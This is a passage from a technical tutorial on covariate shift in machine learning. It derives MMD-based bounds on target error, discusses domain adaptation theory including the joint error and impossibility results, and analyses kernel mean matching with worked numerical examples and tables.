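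CALD's advantage is smaller than the comparison with MMD suggests. The highest predicted probability, a simple measure of confidence, matched CALD on harmful shifts and came within 12 points of CALD's better version on harmless ones. It clearly beat the TabPFN version on harmful shifts. The researchers also chose CALD's learning rate for each dataset using data they knew to be shifted, although a fixed rate gave similar average results. Their proof that the method works covers only severe shifts, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where they checked it.

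Labelling shifts as harmful or harmless by a cut-off in accuracy loss also makes some labels debatable. CALD almost always raised an alarm on a bank marketing dataset that counts as harmless because its loss of 4.4 points is below the cut-off, but some banks would want an alarm for a loss of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harmful from harmless shifts. If the correct label depends only on the input, a model's error is the probability of the region M where its predictions are wrong, so a shift from P to Q changes the error by Q(M) − P(M). A monitor based on features also responds when probability moves around outside M, and without labels the operator does not know where M lies. The researchers sketch an additional signal that would estimate how much probability moves onto M, but leave its development to future work.

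## Bounding target error by MMD: the inequality and two worked examples

MMD tracked lost accuracy in only some of the studies above. Under covariate shift, however, a predictor's error can change by at most the MMD times the RKHS norm of its loss. The strength of this bound depends on the norm, which is about 1 for some losses and infinite for others.

### The inequality for one predictor

Take a predictor h and let g(x) be its expected loss on inputs equal to x, averaged over the labels such inputs can have. The source error is the average of g over the source distribution P, and the target error is its average over the target distribution Q. Under covariate shift, g is the same function in both averages. If g belongs to the kernel's RKHS, the reproducing property turns each average into an inner product with a mean embedding:

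target error − source error = ⟨g, μ(Q) − μ(P)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The length of μ(Q) − μ(P) is the MMD, so

|target error − source error| ≤ ‖g‖ · MMD(P, Q).

The proof assumes only covariate shift and that g is in the RKHS. It doesn't depend on how the predictor was trained, and it needs no target labels.

If θ is the angle between g and μ(Q) − μ(P), the change in error is exactly ‖g‖ · MMD · cos θ. MMD carries no information about θ. At 90° the error stays the same however large the MMD is, and above 90° it falls. This is how the pathology model could do slightly better at one outside hospital and much worse at another when both had the same MMD.

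Adding a constant to g does not affect the change in error, so the bound also holds with ‖g − c‖ for any constant c. This matters for Gaussian kernels, because their RKHS on the whole real line contains no constant function except zero. If a predictor has a 10% chance of error at every input, then g = 0.1 everywhere, which is outside the RKHS even though the error cannot change. Subtracting 0.1 makes the norm zero, so the bound correctly gives no change in error.

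### A loss that the kernel can follow

Let the source be N(0, 1), the target N(1, 1) and the kernel Gaussian with bandwidth 1. Suppose the predictor's expected loss is g(x) = k(x, 2) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2), so the predictor is reliable on most source inputs and always wrong at x = 2. Since g is the kernel function centred at 2, its RKHS norm is √k(2, 2) = 1.

The average of this bump over a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1 is exp(−(m − 2)²/4)/√2, so the source error is 0.26 and the target error is 0.55. The MMD between the two distributions is 0.42, as the first section showed, so the bound on the target error is 0.26 + 0.42 = 0.68. The error rises by 0.29, and the bound allows a rise of 0.42, which is about 45% larger. An operator who could tolerate an error of 0.7 would therefore have a guarantee without needing any target labels.

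Both factors of the bound depend on the bandwidth σ. For this loss, ‖g‖² = 1/(σ√(2 − σ²)) when σ is below √2, and the norm is infinite otherwise.

| Bandwidth σ | Norm of the loss | MMD | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.66 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 1.4 | 1.89 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 10 | infinite | 0.10 | none |

The smallest MMD in the table, at σ = 10, gives no bound because every function in the RKHS varies too slowly to match a bump of width 1. Yet the wide kernel was at least as good as the narrower one at detecting this same shift. A bandwidth that suits a test may therefore be useless for a bound, and a lower MMD after a change of kernel does not mean a better guarantee.

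### Adding the sampling error

The calculation so far uses the true MMD, whereas in practice analysts have only an estimate. Gretton and colleagues prove how far the biased estimate can stray. If the kernel's values lie between 0 and K, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate from m source and n target points is within

2(√(K/m) + √(K/n)) + √(2K(m + n) ln(2/δ)/(mn))

of the true MMD. With 1,000 points on each side, K = 1 and 95% confidence, the two terms are 0.126 and 0.121, which makes a margin of about 0.25. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, to 0.08 with 10,000 points per side.

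In the bound on target error, this margin is also multiplied by ‖g‖. If the estimate in the example equals the true MMD, the bound with 1,000 points per side is 0.26 + 0.42 + 0.25 = 0.93, where the maximum possible loss is 1. With 10,000 points per side, it is 0.76. The source error needs its own small margin, about 0.04 with 1,000 labelled points.

Gretton and colleagues call their bounds "rather conservative", because they hold for every pair of distributions. In this example, each estimated mean embedding typically lies about 0.02 from the true one, so the MMD estimate is far more accurate than the margin of 0.25 suggests. Resampling the data would give a narrower interval, but without a guarantee at a fixed sample size.

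The margin does not contain the dimension of the data, which is the main statistical advantage of MMD over the Wasserstein distance. In a similar bound for the Wasserstein distance, the change in error is at most the steepest slope of g times the distance between the input distributions. This bound covers more losses, since g needs only a limited slope. However, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, note that the usual estimate of the distance from N points is too high by an amount that falls only like N^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, have to add a margin with the same exponent to their Wasserstein bound. Halving the margin takes four times as many points for MMD in any dimension, but about 1,000 times as many for the Wasserstein distance in ten dimensions.

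In 1,000 dimensions the Wasserstein estimate is nearly meaningless. Almost all pairs of points from N(0, I) lie 40 to 50 units apart, so the estimated distance between two samples of 1,000 points is at least about 40 even if they come from the same distribution, whereas the true Wasserstein distance for a shift of one unit in one coordinate is 1.

For MMD, dimension affects the bound through the norm of the loss. At the median bandwidth in 1,000 dimensions, the same shift has an MMD of 0.017. If it raises a predictor's error by 0.29, as in the example above, then the norm of the predictor's loss must be at least 0.29/0.017, or about 17. Multiplying the margin of 0.25 by 17 gives more than 4, and reducing that product to 0.1 would take nearly two million points per side. The rate does not depend on dimension when the norm is fixed, but the norm of a loss that depends on one coordinate among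 many does not stay fixed as coordinates are added.

### A loss that the kernel cannot follow

Now let the source be N(0, 1) again, and let the target be the rippled density from the section on pairs built to look alike, which is the source density times 1 + sin(10x). Suppose the predictor's expected loss at x is g(x) = (1 + sin(10x))/2. The error rises from 0.50 on the source to 0.75 on the target, although the Gaussian-kernel MMD at bandwidth 1 is only 3 × 10⁻⁸.

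This is consistent with the inequality. By the earlier calculation for this pair, an RKHS function whose average changes by 0.25 needs a norm of at least about eight million. The sine is not in the RKHS, even after subtracting 1/2, because functions in that space approach zero far from the origin. A version multiplied by a wide bell curve, so that it fades out slowly, has a norm of about 70 billion, which gives a bound on the target error above 2,000.

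An analyst who assumed a norm of 1 would conclude that the error had risen by at most 0.00000003. At this bandwidth, no feasible sample of unlabelled data would correct the mistake.

Other distances do much better on the same pair.

| Distance | Its value | Multiplied by | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel, σ = 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | norm of about 7 × 10¹⁰ | above 2,000 |
| MMD, Laplace kernel exp(−\|x − y\|) | 0.053 | norm of 6.3 | 0.84 |
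| Wasserstein | 0.064 | steepest slope of 5 | 0.82 |
| Total variation | 0.32 | range of 1 | 0.82 |

The Laplace row uses the sine between −π and π and zero outside, which leaves out a negligible share of the data. In one dimension, the squared norm for this kernel is half the integral of f² plus half the integral of the squared slope of f, so a fast wave raises the norm, but not into the billions. The bound is close to the true error of 0.75, but to use it the analyst would have to know roughly how fast the loss oscillates. With a norm of 6.3, reducing the sampling margin to 0.1 would also take about 250,000 points per side. The Laplace kernel loses much of its advantage in higher dimensions, where its RKHS norm penalises many more derivatives.

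The total variation bound assumes only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, not that it is smooth. It is also tighter than the MMD bound in the first example, 0.64 against 0.68. But total variation can't be estimated from samples without further assumptions. Gretton and colleagues' distribution on m² points, described in the first section, has the maximum total variation distance of 1 from a continuous P, yet samples from the two usually look the same.

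### A whole class of predictors

The inequality for one predictor requires the loss against the true labels to lie in the RKHS, and nobody knows the true labels everywhere. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a second version, including its sampling terms, that avoids this requirement.

Let the predictors come from a class H. Write S(h) and T(h) for the source and target errors of h, and S(h, h′) and T(h, h′) for the average loss between the outputs of two predictors. Let h* be the predictor in H with the smallest sum of source and target error. That sum is the joint error λ. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, and if the loss between any two predictors in H has RKHS norm at most 1, then:

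1. T(h) ≤ T(h*) + T(h, h*), by the triangle inequality.
2. T(h, h*) ≤ S(h, h*) + MMD, by the inequality for one function, applied to the loss between h and h*.
3. S(h, h*) ≤ S(h) + S(h*), by the triangle inequality again.

Together these give

T(h) ≤ S(h) + MMD + λ.

The true labels enter the bound only through the errors of h and h*, so the labelling rule can be arbitrarily irregular and can differ between source and target. Either problem increases λ. When samples replace the true distributions, the theorem in the survey adds terms similar in size to Gretton and colleagues' margin.

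The structure comes from an earlier bound for binary classifiers, which Ben-David et al. (2010) proved in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* using a different distance. Their distance is the largest change between source and target, over all pairs of classifiers in H, in how often the two classifiers disagree.

| | Ben-David bound | MMD bound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0–1 loss | loss with RKHS norm at most 1 that obeys the triangle inequality |
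| Distance | depends on H | depends on the kernel |
| How to estimate it | search over pairs of classifiers | average kernel values |
| Sampling margin depends on | VC dimension of H | largest kernel value |
| Joint error λ | yes | yes |

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, and it can be enormous for neural networks. Redko and colleagues consider it a major advantage that MMD is easy to estimate. The Ben-David distance has the advantage of ignoring any shift that leaves the disagreement rate of every pair of classifiers in H unchanged, such as a change in a feature they never use. MMD responds to such a shift, which loosens the bound unnecessarily.

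The assumptions of the MMD version are also harder to satisfy together than they look. Redko and colleagues consider losses of the form |h − h′|^q. The absolute difference (q = 1) obeys the triangle inequality but has a kink wherever the two predictors cross, whereas functions in a Gaussian kernel's RKHS are smooth. The squared difference (q = 2) belongs to the RKHS of the squared kernel but does not obey the triangle inequality.

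A version for squared loss still follows, because root-mean-square errors do obey that inequality:

√T(h) ≤ √S(h) + √MMD + √S(h*) + √T(h*).

Here the MMD uses the squared kernel, which for a Gaussian kernel means dividing the bandwidth by √2. The square root makes this bound weak when the MMD is small. For example, an MMD of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the bound on the root-mean-square error.

### Interleaved grids

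*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that shows why λ cannot be dropped. The source points are at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98, and the target points are at 0.01, 0.03 and so on up to 0.99. Every source point has label 1 and every target point has label 0. Each classifier predicts 1 below some threshold t and 0 from t upwards.

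Covariate shift holds because no point has two different labels, so one labelling rule covers both grids. Moving each source point by 0.01 turns the source grid into the target grid, and moving a point by a distance s moves its Gaussian kernel function by at most s/σ in the RKHS. The MMD is therefore at most 0.01/σ, or 0.02 at a bandwidth of σ = 0.5. Finer grids make the MMD arbitrarily small.

A threshold of 1 labels every source point correctly and every target point wrongly, even though the MMD is at most 0.02. A monitor that relied only on source accuracy and MMD would miss this failure.

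The joint error λ accounts for nearly all of the failure. A threshold at 0.01 labels every target point correctly but only one of the 50 source points, for a total error of 0.98. No threshold does better, so λ = 0.98. The Ben-David distance is 0.02, because two thresholds disagree on an interval, and the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 1/50. The bound is therefore 0 + 0.02 + 0.98 = 1, which is exactly the true target error.

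The bound for one predictor also holds. A function g that is 0 on the source points and 1 on the target points must rise from 0 to 1 within 0.01. Since its slope is at most ‖g‖/σ, its norm is at least 50 at σ = 0.5, and the MMD times the norm is at least the actual change of 1. As in the ripple example, the loss varies on a scale that the kernel averages away.

Suppose the target points also have label 1, with everything else unchanged. The same threshold then classifies both grids perfectly, so λ is 0. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm that sees only these can tell whether the target error is 0 or 1. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any rich enough class of predictors, covariate shift and a tiny Ben-David distance are not enough to guarantee a low target error. For any learning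 algorithm and any sample size, there is such a case in which the target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. They also prove that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough if the distance is large. A small distance and a small λ together do guarantee a low target error for a predictor with a low source error, with or without covariate shift.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that even very favourable conditions may not help much without target labels. In one of its theorems, which Redko and colleagues reproduce, the class contains only the two constant predictors, and one of them is perfect on the target. The Ben-David distance is zero, and each input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. Reaching a target error of 10% with 90% probability can still require about 0.77√X points, where X is the number of possible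 inputs. For a trillion possible inputs, that is about 775,000 points, whereas a single labelled target point would reveal which constant to choose.

### Quantities that nobody observes

Both bounds require a number that the data do not provide. For one predictor, it is ‖g‖. Labelled source data give a lower bound on ‖g‖, because the minimum-norm RKHS function that fits the observed expected losses has norm at most ‖g‖. They give no upper bound, because g may oscillate between or beyond the observed points, as it does on the interleaved grids.

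The class version makes the norm easier to work with, because it involves differences between predictors rather than the unknown labels. An analyst can compute a limit on the norm for a kernel method whose norm is known, but there is usually no usable limit for a deep network on raw inputs. The common assumption that the norm is at most 1 is restrictive, because it means the loss can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. A loss that climbs from 0 to 1 over a tenth of the bandwidth has a norm of at least 10, so with 1,000 points per side the sampling margin alone is at least 2.5.

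A classifier's expected 0–1 loss at x normally has no finite norm in a Gaussian RKHS, whatever the bandwidth. Every function in the RKHS is continuous, but this loss is the probability of error at x, which jumps from p to 1 − p at a decision boundary unless the two labels are equally likely there.

There are two ways round this. The first is to bound a smooth loss that controls the error rate. If labels are 0 and 1 and the classifier rounds its output at 1/2, each mistake has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the error rate is at most four times the mean squared error. This bound can be loose. For example, a mean squared error below 0.1 only guarantees an error rate below 40%.

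The second way is to replace g with a nearby function f in the RKHS, which adds to the bound the average of |g − f| under the source plus its average under the target. Gretton and colleagues note that, on a bounded region, functions from a Gaussian RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The functions f and g then need to differ mainly in a strip around the decision boundary, and the analyst can count the unlabelled target points inside it. A narrower strip reduces the added term but increases the norm of f.

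λ is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends on target labels. Some users argue that it must be small when people can label both kinds of data easily. In the case of CIFAR-10 and its re-collected test set, for example, people did about equally well on both. That shows that a good rule exists, but λ is the error of the best predictor in a particular class, and the class may not contain that rule.

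A modest number of target labels is enough to put an upper limit on λ. Since λ is the smallest sum of source and target errors in the class, the sum for any predictor in the class is at least λ. Suppose an analyst trains a network from the class on labelled data from both distributions, and it has 3% error on held-out source data and 5% on held-out target data. Then λ is at most about 0.08, apart from sampling error. The analyst could also use the target labels to measure the original predictor's target error directly.

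### Bounds that replace λ

Some newer bounds omit λ by assuming more about the labels. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) assumes that the source and target graphs share a labelling function and that the loss lies in an RKHS. The target error is then at most the source error plus the norm of the loss times a Wasserstein distance, where the distance between two points is the distance between their kernel functions. Redko and colleagues prove that such a Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the MMD, so with an ordinary kernel the MMD inequality for one predictor would give a bound at least as tight. Both bounds avoid λ but again depend on the unknown norm of the loss.

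Other bounds measure the change in labels directly. Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, compared the joint distributions of inputs and labels, which removes the need for a separate λ but requires target labels. Zhao and colleagues (2019) replaced λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling functions. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this difference is not well defined when the two distributions cover different regions. In the interleaved grids example, the source has no point at 0.01, so the source's label there could be anything.

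Their solution is to compare labels at neighbouring points instead of at the same point. They compute an optimal transport plan, which pairs source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance is as small as possible, plus a small entropy term that makes the plan unique. The bound is

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ · (input shift) + L · (label shift).

The input shift is the cost of the transport plan, and the label shift is the average difference between the labels the plan pairs. L_h is the steepest slope of the predictor, and L′ and L are the steepest slopes of the loss with respect to the prediction and the label. The formula covers regression and noisy labels as well as classification.

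For the interleaved grids, the best plan without the entropy term pairs each source point with the target point 0.01 to its right. The input shift is 0.01, and the label shift is 1 because every pair has opposite labels. The predictor that outputs 1 everywhere has slope zero, so with absolute loss the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is the true target error. When the target labels are also 1, the label shift and the bound are both 0.

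This bound uses a transport distance instead of MMD, and transport distances are poorly estimated in high dimensions. To correct for this, Chen and Xia split each sample in half and measure the distance between the halves, which indicates how much distance sampling alone creates. They subtract this from the measured distance between source and target. On simulated data in 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance, while the usual estimate was far too high.

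The 2026 version of their work tests the bound on three tasks. In the first, they trained a network to predict enzyme stability on 60 families and applied it to 120 others. The estimated bound lay slightly above the actual error for most families, and much of the bound came from the label shift. This suggests that the relation between an enzyme's features and its stability differs between families, which comparing inputs alone would not reveal. On handwritten digits with shifting colours, the bound also followed the test error closely. On PACS, a collection of images in different styles, it was much looser but still rose and fell with the error during training.

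Estimating the label shift requires labels from both distributions. With 1,000 labelled target points, an analyst could measure the target error directly to within about 0.04, without a bound. Chen and Xia's method adds a breakdown of the possible loss into a part due to inputs and a part due to labels, which can help an operator decide whether to collect more varied data or to relabel. When labels are noisy, two paired points can have different labels by chance even if nothing has changed, so the estimate overstates the label shift.

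The guarantees for the estimates are also weaker than Gretton and colleagues' margin for MMD. They hold only above an unspecified sample size and depend on unknown properties of the distributions. The theorem for input shift assumes the entropy term is absent, while the theorem for label shift requires it, so no single setting has both guarantees. Chen and Xia used the entropy term throughout their experiments.

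## Kernel mean matching: reweighting the training data

The bounds in the last section take the MMD between source and target as given. An analyst can also lower it by giving some source points more weight than others, so that the weighted sample resembles the target. Kernel mean matching (KMM) chooses the weights that bring the source's weighted mean embedding as close as possible to the target's. *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (Huang, Smola and colleagues, 2006) introduced the method, and *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching* (Gretton, Smola and colleagues, 2009) gave a fuller account. More recently, *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) applies it to data whose points are not independent, and *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) describes it in work on estimating a dataset's value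 for the later stages of model training.

### Importance weights

The ideal weight for a source point x is the density ratio β(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the source and target densities. Statisticians call it the importance weight. If patients over 70 supply 10% of the source scans and 30% of the target scans, each of their source scans should count three times. Under covariate shift, with g(x) again the expected loss at x,

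target error = E β(x) g(x), with x drawn from the source.

The weighted average of the losses on labelled source points therefore estimates the target error, so training a model to minimise this average fits it to the target distribution.

In practice the density ratio is unknown, and dividing one estimated density by another is risky because a small error in p(x) where p(x) is small can produce a very large weight. With a characteristic kernel, the density ratio is the only weighting of the source distribution that makes the MMD exactly zero, so KMM searches for weights that make the MMD small, without estimating either density.

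### The quadratic program

With m source points xᵢ and n target points zⱼ, KMM minimises

(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢβⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ k(xᵢ, zⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |Σβᵢ − m| ≤ mε. Adding the average similarity among the target points, which doesn't depend on the weights, gives the biased estimate of MMD² for the weighted source sample. The second sum rewards weight on source points that lie near target points, and the first discourages piling weight onto source points that lie close together. The problem is convex, so standard software finds the global minimum.

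The cap B limits the influence of any one point. The other constraint keeps the average weight near 1, as it would be for a density ratio. Huang and colleagues suggest an ε of about B/√m, because the average of the true ratio over a sample varies by about that much. The constraints in their experiments were very loose, with B set to 1,000 and ε to 1 − 1/√m. With 1,000 source points, the total weight could therefore lie between about 30 and 1,970.

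In this example, the source points are 0, 1 and 2, the target points are 1, 2 and 2, the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the source weights sum to exactly 3. A classifier that is right at 0 and 1 and wrong at 2 has a target error of 0.67.

| Weights on 0, 1 and 2 | MMD | Estimated target error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (unweighted) | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 2 (KMM) | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0, 1.5, 1.5 (KMM with B = 1.5) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

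KMM drops the point at 0 and counts the point at 2 twice. Capping the weights at 1.5 moves the surplus weight to the nearest neighbour, and the resulting estimate falls between the other two estimates.

If one of the target points moves from 2 to 5, where there are no source points nearby, the MMD is 0.47 without weights and 0.42 with the best ones, which are 0.56, 0.88 and 1.57. The weights must still sum to 3, so the source points have to take the third of the weight that belongs to the unmatched target point. Some of it goes to the source point at 0, where there is no target point. *KMM-CP* (2026), which uses KMM to build prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, addresses this with a selective version that also chooses which target points to match and leaves out those without source support. Some patients then get no prediction with guaranteed coverage.

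### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for KMM assume covariate shift and also require the source to cover every region where the target has mass. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that if the two distributions don't overlap, the target average can't be estimated even when both densities are known exactly. On the interleaved grids in the last section, the classifier is right at every source point, so any weighting gives an estimated target error of 0, whether the true error is 0 or 1.

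The second assumption is that the density ratio never exceeds some bound B. Even with the true ratio as weights, sampling noise leaves some MMD, which Huang and colleagues bound by a multiple of √(B²/m + 1/n), where m and n are the numbers of source and target points. The dimension of the data doesn't appear in this expression, but B is squared, so B = 10 requires 100 times as many source points as B = 1 to keep the B²/m term the same size.

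The third assumption concerns the regression function, the expected label (or loss) at each x. If it lies in the kernel's RKHS, the weights don't have to equal the density ratio, because weights that match the mean embeddings also match the function's averages. Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, turned this into a guarantee for estimating the average target label, or equally a classifier's target error. For labels between 0 and 1 and a Gaussian kernel, the estimate is within

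(1 + 2‖g‖) √(2(B²/m + 1/n) ln(6/δ))

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With ‖g‖ = 1, B = 2, 1,000 points per side and 95% confidence, this is 0.66, which is almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 43,000 points per side, or 870,000 if B is 10.

Yu and Szepesvári consider the assumption that the function g lies in the RKHS "nearly impossible", and they also analyse the case where it lies outside. The convergence rate then depends on how well RKHS functions of norm at most R can approximate g. If the approximation error falls like R^(−θ/2), the rate depends on θ.

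| Regression function | Error of KMM shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| In the RKHS | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| Outside it, θ = 2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as much |
| Outside it, not smooth, Gaussian kernel | (log n)^(−s), here s = 1 | the square of n |

In the last row, halving the error obtained with 1,000 points takes about a million points. The theorem behind that row applies only to functions that the RKHS can approximate uniformly. This excludes a classifier's probability of error, which jumps at the decision boundary. So with a Gaussian kernel, none of the three results covers ordinary classification error.

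An alternative to weighting is to fit the regression function on the source and average its predictions over the target points. Yu and Szepesvári found a better rate for KMM than for a standard version of this plug-in method, whose guarantee improved only as n^(−1/4) in the source sample even in the best case. Adil and Błasiok dispute this advantage for functions inside the RKHS. They show that with a different regression method, the plug-in approach needs about (MB/e)² source points to reach an error of e, where M is a bound on the norm, matching the guarantee for KMM. They conclude that existing theory doesn't explain why KMM often does better in practice.

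Their own algorithms make assumptions about the densities but assume only that the function is bounded. They prove that estimating the two densities separately does work if the analyst discards points with a very large estimated ratio and the densities can be learned from a reasonable amount of data. Their most general result covers any pair of densities whose log ratio lies in an RKHS, but the number of samples needed grows as B⁴/e⁸, so halving the error would take 256 times as much data.

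### Errors in the weights

A further problem is that a training algorithm may respond to individual weights as well as to their overall balance. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) bounds the difference in target error between a kernel method trained with KMM weights and the same method trained with the true weights. The bound is proportional to √(B²/m + 1/n) and to the square root of the kernel matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

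The condition number can be very large when points are close together. With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, it is about 9 for points at 0, 1 and 2, but about 90,000 for points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which makes the bound about 100 times larger. Nearby points have almost the same kernel function, so moving weight between them barely changes the mean embedding, and KMM can't reliably determine how to divide the weight. This is harmless if the loss is nearly the same at all of them, as it is for a smooth function. The bound covers the worst case, so it may greatly overstate the resulting error.

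### Why a small MMD after weighting proves little

A small MMD after weighting is weaker evidence that the distributions match than a small MMD before weighting, because KMM chooses the weights to minimise the MMD and does so partly by fitting noise. Suppose all six points in the first worked example came from one distribution, uniform on 0, 1 and 2. The correct weights are then 1, 1 and 1, which leave an MMD of 0.44. KMM instead brings the MMD to zero by discarding a third of the source data, even though there is no shift to correct. The KMM weights always give an MMD at least as low as the true density ratio does, as long as the true ratio satisfies the constraints.

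An analyst can remove part of this bias by computing the weights from half of the target points and measuring the MMD against the other half. A low MMD on that second half still limits the error only for losses with a small RKHS norm, by the inequality in the last section.

The MMD also hides the cost of uneven weights. If the losses have equal variance, a weighted average is as noisy as a plain average of

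n_eff = (Σβᵢ)² / Σβᵢ²

points, known as the effective sample size. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source points have a weight of 50 and the others share the remaining 500 equally. Then n_eff is 1,000,000/25,250, or about 40. For a classifier with a true error of 50%, the standard error of the estimate rises from 0.016 to 0.08. The worked example went from 3 points to 1.8.

Weighting by the true density ratio can reduce the effective sample size just as much. When N(0, 1) shifts to N(1, 1), the ratio is exp(x − 1/2) and its average square under the source is e, so 1,000 source points have an effective sample size of about 370. For a shift of two standard deviations, the average square is e⁴ and the effective sample size is about 18. The average squares multiply across independent coordinates, so a shift of one standard deviation in each of five coordinates reduces the effective sample size to about 7.

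Reweighting shrinks the effective sample size even if the shift is irrelevant. In the earlier example with two measurements per patient, correcting for the rise of 2 in the unused measurement would reduce 1,000 labelled patients to the equivalent of about 18 and gain nothing. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that weighting for an irrelevant shift increases the error, while ignoring a relevant one leaves a bias. Its method therefore computes the weights on a learned low-dimensional representation.

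### Experiments from 2006 and 2008

Huang and colleagues first tried KMM on an artificial problem, fitting a straight line to noisy points from a cubic curve. They drew 100 source points from N(0.5, 0.5²) and used N(0, 0.3²) as the target. KMM beat both an older weighting method and the true density ratio. Weighting by the true ratio reduces the effective sample to about 42 points, so smoother weights can reduce the noise by more than they add in bias.

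They then ran 23 experiments on standard datasets, selecting the training points in a deliberately biased way. They compared KMM with no weighting and with weighting that used the true selection probabilities. KMM had a lower error than no weighting in all 23 experiments, although some differences were tiny (0.280 against 0.283 on credit data), and it was the most accurate of the three methods in 13. KMM also helped when the selection depended on the label, which breaks the covariate shift assumption. It did not help on the smaller datasets, and the researchers attribute this to the loss of effective sample size.

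Two years later, Cortes and colleagues tested KMM on nine regression datasets from the 2006 paper. The table gives the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so always predicting the mean would score 1.

| Dataset | 2006: unweighted | 2006: KMM | 2008: unweighted | 2008: KMM | 2008: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.654 | 0.709 | 0.623 |
| Bank32nh | 23 | 19 | 0.903 | 0.691 | 0.635 |
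| Bank8FM | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.085 | 0.079 | 0.068 |
| California housing | 2.29 | 1.24 | 0.395 | 0.595 | 0.375 |
| Cpu-act | 10 | 1.9 | 0.673 | 0.518 | 0.568 |
| Cpu-small | 9 | 2.0 | 0.682 | 0.531 | 0.408 |
| Boston housing | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.509 | 0.469 | 0.482 |
| Kin8nm | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.594 | 0.704 | 0.574 |
| Puma8nh | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.685 | 0.903 | 0.641 |

In the 2008 experiments by Cortes and colleagues, KMM helped on five datasets and hurt on four, compared with no weighting. The simpler method in the last column groups similar points with a decision tree and weights each group by its ratio of unlabelled to labelled points. It did better than no weighting on all nine datasets. The design favoured weighting, because they tried ten random selection biases per dataset and reported the one where ideal weights helped most.

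The two studies used different biases, kernel widths and learning algorithms, so the table can't show which of these reversed the result. But the 2006 models were much worse before weighting, and even after KMM improved them, they did worse than predicting the mean on four datasets. Weighting can help a poorly fitting model more, because it determines where the model should fit well. The 2009 chapter likewise reports the most consistent gains for models "simpler" than the data might suggest.

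KMM is also hard to tune. Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way to cross-validate it, because it computes weights only for the points it was given, not for held-out ones.

### The density ratio as a limit on every method

If the model is flexible enough to contain the true function, weighting may be unnecessary. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which minimises the squared error on the source plus a penalty on the squared RKHS norm. They assumed that the true function lies in the RKHS and that the density ratio never exceeds B. For an RKHS of finite dimension D, the squared error on the target is then at most about

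(noise variance) × B × D / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. They also proved that no method, weighted or not, can do better for every pair of distributions with that B. In the worst case, then, n source points are worth n/B target points.

Ordinary kernel ridge regression reaches this limit without weights, if the analyst weakens the penalty as B grows. For a kernel whose eigenvalues fall like 1/j², the best penalty is proportional to B^(−1/3), so a ratio of up to 8 halves it. A closely related method minimises the source error over all functions whose norm is at most that of the true function. It is just as good as ridge regression without covariate shift, but if B grows like n^(2/3), its worst-case error never goes to zero, while the error of ridge regression falls like n^(−2/9).

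Requiring a bounded ratio rules out some mild shifts. With a source of N(0, 0.9) and a target of N(0, 1), the ratio grows without limit in the tails, yet its average square is only 1.006, so the effective sample size is more than 99% of n. Ma and colleagues cover such cases by assuming only that this average square is at most some number V². They weight the source points by the density ratio, capping the weights at √(nV²), which is about 32 for 1,000 points in this example. They reach nearly the same limit as before, with V² in place of B. The weights help here, but the method requires the true ratio.

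Later work relaxes these assumptions. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) points out that the weighted result requires a common upper bound on the kernel's eigenfunctions, which is hard to check, and extends the theory to functions outside the RKHS. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) replaces the known ratio with an estimated one. Its analysis allows the unlabelled sample to be polynomially larger than the labelled one, because an unbounded ratio is hard to estimate.

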